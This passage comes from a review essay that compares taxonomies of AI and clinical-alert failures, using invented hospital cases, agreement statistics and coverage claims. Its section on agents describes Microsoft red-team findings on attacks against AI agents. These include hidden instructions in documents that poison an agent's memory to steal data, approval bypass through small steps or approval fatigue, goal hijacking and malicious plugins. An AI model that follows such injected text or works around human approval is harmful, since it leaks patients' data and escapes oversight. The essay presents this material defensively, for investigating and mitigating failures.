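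Wright and colleagues classify each case separately by its cause, how staff discovered it, when it began, and how it affected the alerts. The most common causes were building a well-designed rule incorrectly (14 cases), designing the rule incorrectly (11), failing to update a rule for a new code (10) and defects in the record software (10). In 37 cases the alert had never worked properly. Recording the cause separately from the effect avoids the confusion between the two that Pai found in Microsoft's catalogue. The taxonomy's main limitation for AI systems is that none of the listed causes involves training data, because the cases largely concern rules that people wrote by hand.

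*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts threats by area of risk so that a company can estimate what each might cost. The nine areas are misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, bias, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and theft of intellectual property. Huwyler derived them from 47 publications and divided them into 53 narrower threats.

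Some of these threats overlap. "Tainted open-source models" are listed under poisoning and "compromised pre-trained models" under supply chain, although one tampered download could be both. The overlap matters more in a financial model than in a checklist. If a company expects such a download once in ten years at a cost of $1 million, its expected loss is $100,000 a year. Entering the event under both headings would double that estimate.

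In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) categorize what people did after AI failures, although they say they present a taxonomy of systemic AI failures. They began with an existing four-category list of safety measures from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and used a language model to extract the responses reported in thousands of news articles. They then added four categories: restricting or withdrawing the system, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance and denial.

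An investigator could use these categories to find out how other organisations responded to a similar incident, but not to answer the question in the title, because the number of articles that mention a response doesn't show whether it worked. Denial is an odd kind of mitigation, since Popchanovska and colleagues describe it as limiting a company's liability without directly reducing the harm.

The power-grid researchers Schnitzer and colleagues organise causes by who should deal with them and when. They give each cause a stage in the lifecycle, a level (the software or its wider application) and a mode (technical, procedural or socio-technical). A technical cause such as overfitting has a standard measurement, a procedural one such as a badly chosen model needs a documented argument, and a socio-technical one such as discrimination needs a value judgement. This helps a project manager assign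 work, but only after somebody has found the cause.

### The same four failures under three schemes

The table applies three of these schemes to four invented hospital failures.

| Failure | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Raji and colleagues | Wright and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory changes its unit for lactate, and a sepsis tool stops flagging septic patients | Unintentional: distribution shift | Post-deployment: poor robustness | Cause: new value. Effect: no alert when there should be one |
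| A tool claims to predict from facial features which patients will misuse painkillers | Unintentional: incomplete testing, at best | Impossible task | Cause: design error. Effect: alerts for the wrong patients |
| An intruder adds false training records, and the tool misses sepsis on one ward | Intentional: poisoning | Post-deployment: adversarial attack | Cause: none fits. Effect: no alert when there should be one |
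| A nurse ignores a correct alert | None | Engineering: missing safety feature, if nobody else receives unanswered alerts | None, because the alert worked as designed |

The schemes largely agree about the lactate failure, and any of them would lead an engineer to look for a change after launch. Wright and colleagues' class is the most useful because it comes with a specific remedy, better communication between those who manage codes and units and those who maintain the alerts.

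The remedy for the painkiller tool depends heavily on which taxonomy is used to classify its failure. A developer who is told the problem is "incomplete testing" or "design error" is likely to test more or redesign the tool. If no facial feature predicts misuse of painkillers, either response would waste money, and the hospital should withdraw the tool. Raji and colleagues concede that arguments about impossibility sometimes rest on contested grounds and may need support from other evidence of failure. A hospital could run the tests first and treat a poor result as a reason to stop rather than try again.

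An analyst who had only Wright and colleagues' list, which has no class for attacks, might label the poisoned records a "build error", correct them and leave the intruder's password active. Raji and colleagues' scheme includes the attack but classes it as a failure after deployment, although this intruder acted during data collection.

Only one of the three schemes covers the nurse's role, and only if we assume the software should have passed the alert to somebody else. Huwyler's nine areas don't cover it either, but they fit the lactate failure well because he lists "upstream data changes" as a kind of drift. For decision support, the Navy taxonomy's clearest advantage over these others is its five operator modes.

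### Do different people choose the same class?

A taxonomy is not very useful for counting failures if two analysts classify the same case differently. Researchers usually test this by having people classify the same cases independently and calculating how far their agreement exceeds chance.

Suppose two analysts each sort 100 incidents and each labels 10 as attacks. They agree on 88 of the 100, which sounds good. But two people who labelled 10 per cent of cases as attacks at random would agree on 82 per cent of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common measure, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

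(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the analysts agree on only 4 of the 16 incidents that at least one of them called an attack.

None of the schemes compared here comes with a figure like this. Raji and colleagues refined their tags in meetings. Wright and colleagues sorted their cases together over three rounds, which produces a consensus but doesn't show whether another team would have reached it. Huwyler doesn't mention a second person checking his classifications. Popchanovska and colleagues had GPT-5-mini assign the labels and reviewed 300 texts by hand, but they don't report how many labels were right. They do report that rewording the model's instructions changed each category's share by only 1 to 3 percentage points, but the shares could be that stable even if the model made the same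 mistakes every time.

Reasonable analysts could classify the failure of Epic's sepsis model differently. Raji and colleagues call it an implementation failure because testing before release may have been insufficient. But they treat the choice of inputs and target as part of design, and later evidence from Michigan suggested that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders and that its target was based on billing codes. An analyst with that evidence would probably call it a design failure. Because the classification can depend on the evidence available, a database of failures needs to record the date of each classification and the evidence behind it.

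Other cases belong in two classes. Raji and colleagues use IBM's cancer software as an example of both misrepresented capabilities and a task made practically impossible by fragmented patient records. They note that communication failures often accompany other kinds. If a database allows only one class per case, its totals will depend on which class each analyst considers more important.

### How many incidents do they cover?

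Huwyler makes the strongest claim about coverage, reporting that his taxonomy fitted all 133 incidents he took from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. This is a fairer test than classifying the cases used to build a taxonomy, because his areas came mainly from the literature. Even so, up to about 2 per cent of incidents could fall outside the taxonomy, assuming that the sample was random and he classified every case correctly.

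His account of the results is also inconsistent. In the methods section, he describes incidents from 2019 to 2025 and says the most common problems were unreliable outputs and bias. In the results section, he describes incidents from May to November 2025, of which 61 per cent involved misuse, 27 per cent involved unreliable outputs and very few involved bias. Readers can't tell which description is right, so neither is a reliable basis for setting priorities.

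Broad classes also make full coverage easy to achieve. Dividing failures into "attack" and "everything else" would cover every incident but wouldn't help anyone fix them. Coverage is informative only if analysts also agree on the classes and the classes lead to different remedies.

Popchanovska and colleagues claim a 67 per cent increase in coverage over MIT's list. They assigned 14,365 labels to the original subcategories and 9,629 to new ones, and the second number is 67 per cent of the first. The share of all 23,994 labels that fell outside the original list, 40 per cent, is a clearer measure. The number of subcategories grew by 39 per cent, from 23 to 32. The result suggests that a list based only on published frameworks misses much of what happens in practice, such as lawsuits and product withdrawals.

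Wright and colleagues do not claim that their ten causes of malfunction are exhaustive, and a later paper suggests one gap. One cause listed in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* is that alerts conflict because they share the same trigger, which none of the ten clearly covers.

#### Why the counts are not failure rates

Even a perfect classification can only count the failures that somebody noticed. In Wright and colleagues' collection of 68 malfunctions, 33 caused alerts to appear when they shouldn't have and 18 stopped alerts that should have appeared. These counts don't show that unwanted alerts are nearly twice as common, because users discovered 37 of the malfunctions, and they are much more likely to complain about an alert that interrupts them than to notice one that is missing. At one hospital, an alert that normally appeared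 over 1,000 times a day vanished for four days when a connection to an outside service broke. Nobody complained, and the failure was found by automated monitoring.

Misuse dominates Huwyler's results partly because news outlets are more likely to report a fake video of a politician than a bank's model that slowly gets worse. He acknowledges that companies seldom disclose bias and drift, so a hospital that planned its testing around his percentages would prepare for the wrong problems.

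### Do analysts with a taxonomy find more faults?

There appears to be no published experiment testing whether any of these schemes helps people find faults. The evidence shows only that people have adopted them. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its development process so that engineers who build learned systems consider threats from the catalogue before release. Wright, Ash and colleagues (2018), in *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts*, based a Delphi study on the taxonomy of alert malfunctions. Experts answered successive rounds of questions to identify ways of preventing the malfunctions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints Raji and colleagues' table. Adoption suggests that readers find the classes sensible, but people who use a sensible list may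 still be no better at finding faults.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could plant 20 faults in a copy of a hospital's alert system, ask 40 engineers to look for them, and give a random half of the engineers a taxonomy. They would then compare the two groups on faults found, false leads and time taken. Some of the planted faults should be of kinds the taxonomy omits, because a list can draw attention away from anything that isn't on it.

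A third group with the alert logs and no taxonomy would also be useful. Wright and colleagues found 17 of their 68 malfunctions by reviewing how often alerts appeared, which required no theory about the cause. If log review finds more faults per hour, a hospital should start with it and then use the taxonomy to work out what went wrong.

### What agents add

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025, resulted from a failure mode and effects analysis of existing agents and agents the company expected to exist. An agent in a hospital, for example, might read a referral letter, look up the relevant guideline, draft an order for a scan and book the appointment. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, led the work.

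Microsoft sorts failures by whether they affect security or safety, and by whether they are novel or existing. Security failures damage the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures harm users or society, for example by giving some users worse service. Novel failures, such as faulty communication between several agents, occur only in agents. Bias and fabrication are existing failures that may become more likely or more harmful in an agent.

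#### Failures that spread

Mistakes can accumulate over the steps of a task. If an agent takes ten steps and gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, it completes the task correctly only about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰), assuming that the errors are independent and nothing catches them. An agent may also carry out a later step correctly using wrong information from an earlier one. If it misreads the letter and looks up the wrong disease, it can follow the guideline exactly and still book the wrong scan, and an investigator who examined only the booking would find no fault in it.

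A failure can outlast its source when an agent has permanent memory. If hidden text in a referral letter corrupts a summary written by an assistant without such memory, removing the letter solves the problem for the next patient. But an agent with permanent memory may have stored the hidden instruction and keep following it in later sessions. Microsoft's case study shows how an attacker could use a corrupted memory to steal data. The company recommends checking every new memory from outside the agent, restricting which components can read the memory, and controlling the format of its contents. To reproduce an agent's mistake, an investigator therefore needs a copy of its memory from the day of the mistake, as well as the model and the input.

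#### Advice that turns into action

A doctor using an advisory tool reads the recommendation and then writes an order, but a doctor using an agent may approve "complete this referral" and leave the agent to send records, order tests and book appointments. That one approval covers several decisions, some of which the doctor never sees.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of red-team attacks on deployed agents, and reports that getting around human approval was the failure the team exploited most consistently. Sometimes people had too many requests to approve to keep reading them carefully. Sometimes the agent moved towards a harmful result in small steps, none of which seemed to need review. In several tests, outside material led to a serious outcome, such as stolen data, without any human action after someone had started the agent.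 A system operating this way is direct automation, even if its supplier describes it differently.

Microsoft recommends splitting a bundled request into separate actions and requiring stricter approval for those that are hard to reverse. It also recommends that the approval message summarise the agent's actual commands rather than the agent's description of them. Otherwise a doctor might approve "update the patient's file" without learning that the agent will also send the file to an outside address.

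The 2026 revision adds seven classes.

| New class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | A third-party tool or template contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal |
| Trust escalation between agents | One agent claims permissions that it lacks, and another accepts the claim |
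| Visual attack | Content on a screen affects the agent but looks harmless to a person |
| Session contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps, though no single step looks wrong |
| Plugin and protocol abuse | An attacker exploits the standard connections between a model and its tools |
| Disclosure of capabilities | The agent reveals its tools or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan |

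These classes again mix causes with effects. A malicious plugin that redirected an agent would belong to both plugin abuse, which is a cause, and goal hijacking, which is an effect. All seven classes also concern attacks, probably because a red team supplied the evidence. But an agent can contaminate its own session without an attacker, by misreading a letter at the start, and a hospital should test for that too.

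Microsoft calls the frequency of bypassed approvals "very high" but does not report the number of tests or successes, so the rate for an ordinary hospital agent is unknown. It also says the year's tests contradicted some predictions in the 2025 version but does not identify them. There is better evidence that one of the routes exists outside Microsoft's tests. After the open-source agent software OpenClaw appeared in January 2026, investigators found 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace, including some that posed as trading tools and stole passwords.

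### One common scheme or many?

A common scheme would let organisations learn from one another's failures, but even the people who collect incidents use different terms. Popchanovska and colleagues combined three databases that define harm, risk and incident differently, and first had to review each one's documentation by hand. A shared vocabulary also helps engineers, lawyers and officials discuss the same event. Siva Kumar and colleagues noticed that developers and lawyers tended to interpret machine learning failures as familiar software attacks, such as data theft, which could lead them to choose the wrong defence.

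The case for specialised schemes is that detailed classes are easier to act on. Wright and colleagues found seven malfunctions that began when staff moved an alert from one computer environment to another, for example from testing into live use. They hadn't expected so many and recommend better tools for moving alerts. Under Raji and colleagues' scheme, these malfunctions would probably count as implementation failures, along with Idaho's bad data, and the pattern of alerts failing after a move would be hidden.

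An even narrower class can be useful. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that involved how patients take a drug. A common cause was a list that included forms of a drug that don't reach the whole body. For example, a rule meant for patients who inhale a steroid into their lungs might also fire for those who use it as a nasal spray. A pharmacist who knows about this class can check every such list in an afternoon, but the class would be of no use to a ship's crew.

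The two approaches are compatible if the common part is small. Every organisation could record what users observed, when the failure began, how somebody discovered it and whether there was evidence of an attack or an operator error, then add a cause from its own list. For the lactate failure, a hospital would record that alerts stopped after launch, that a fall in the daily count revealed this, and that the local cause was a new laboratory unit. A navy would use the same fields for a radar update that made its aid miss small drones. The causes are unrelated, but the two organisations could still compare how long silent failures last and which monitoring catches them. Wright and colleagues' separate classifications are already close to this design, but would need a field for how the user responded. Somebody would also have to keep the local lists up to date, since Microsoft's list for agents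 needed seven new classes after 14 months.
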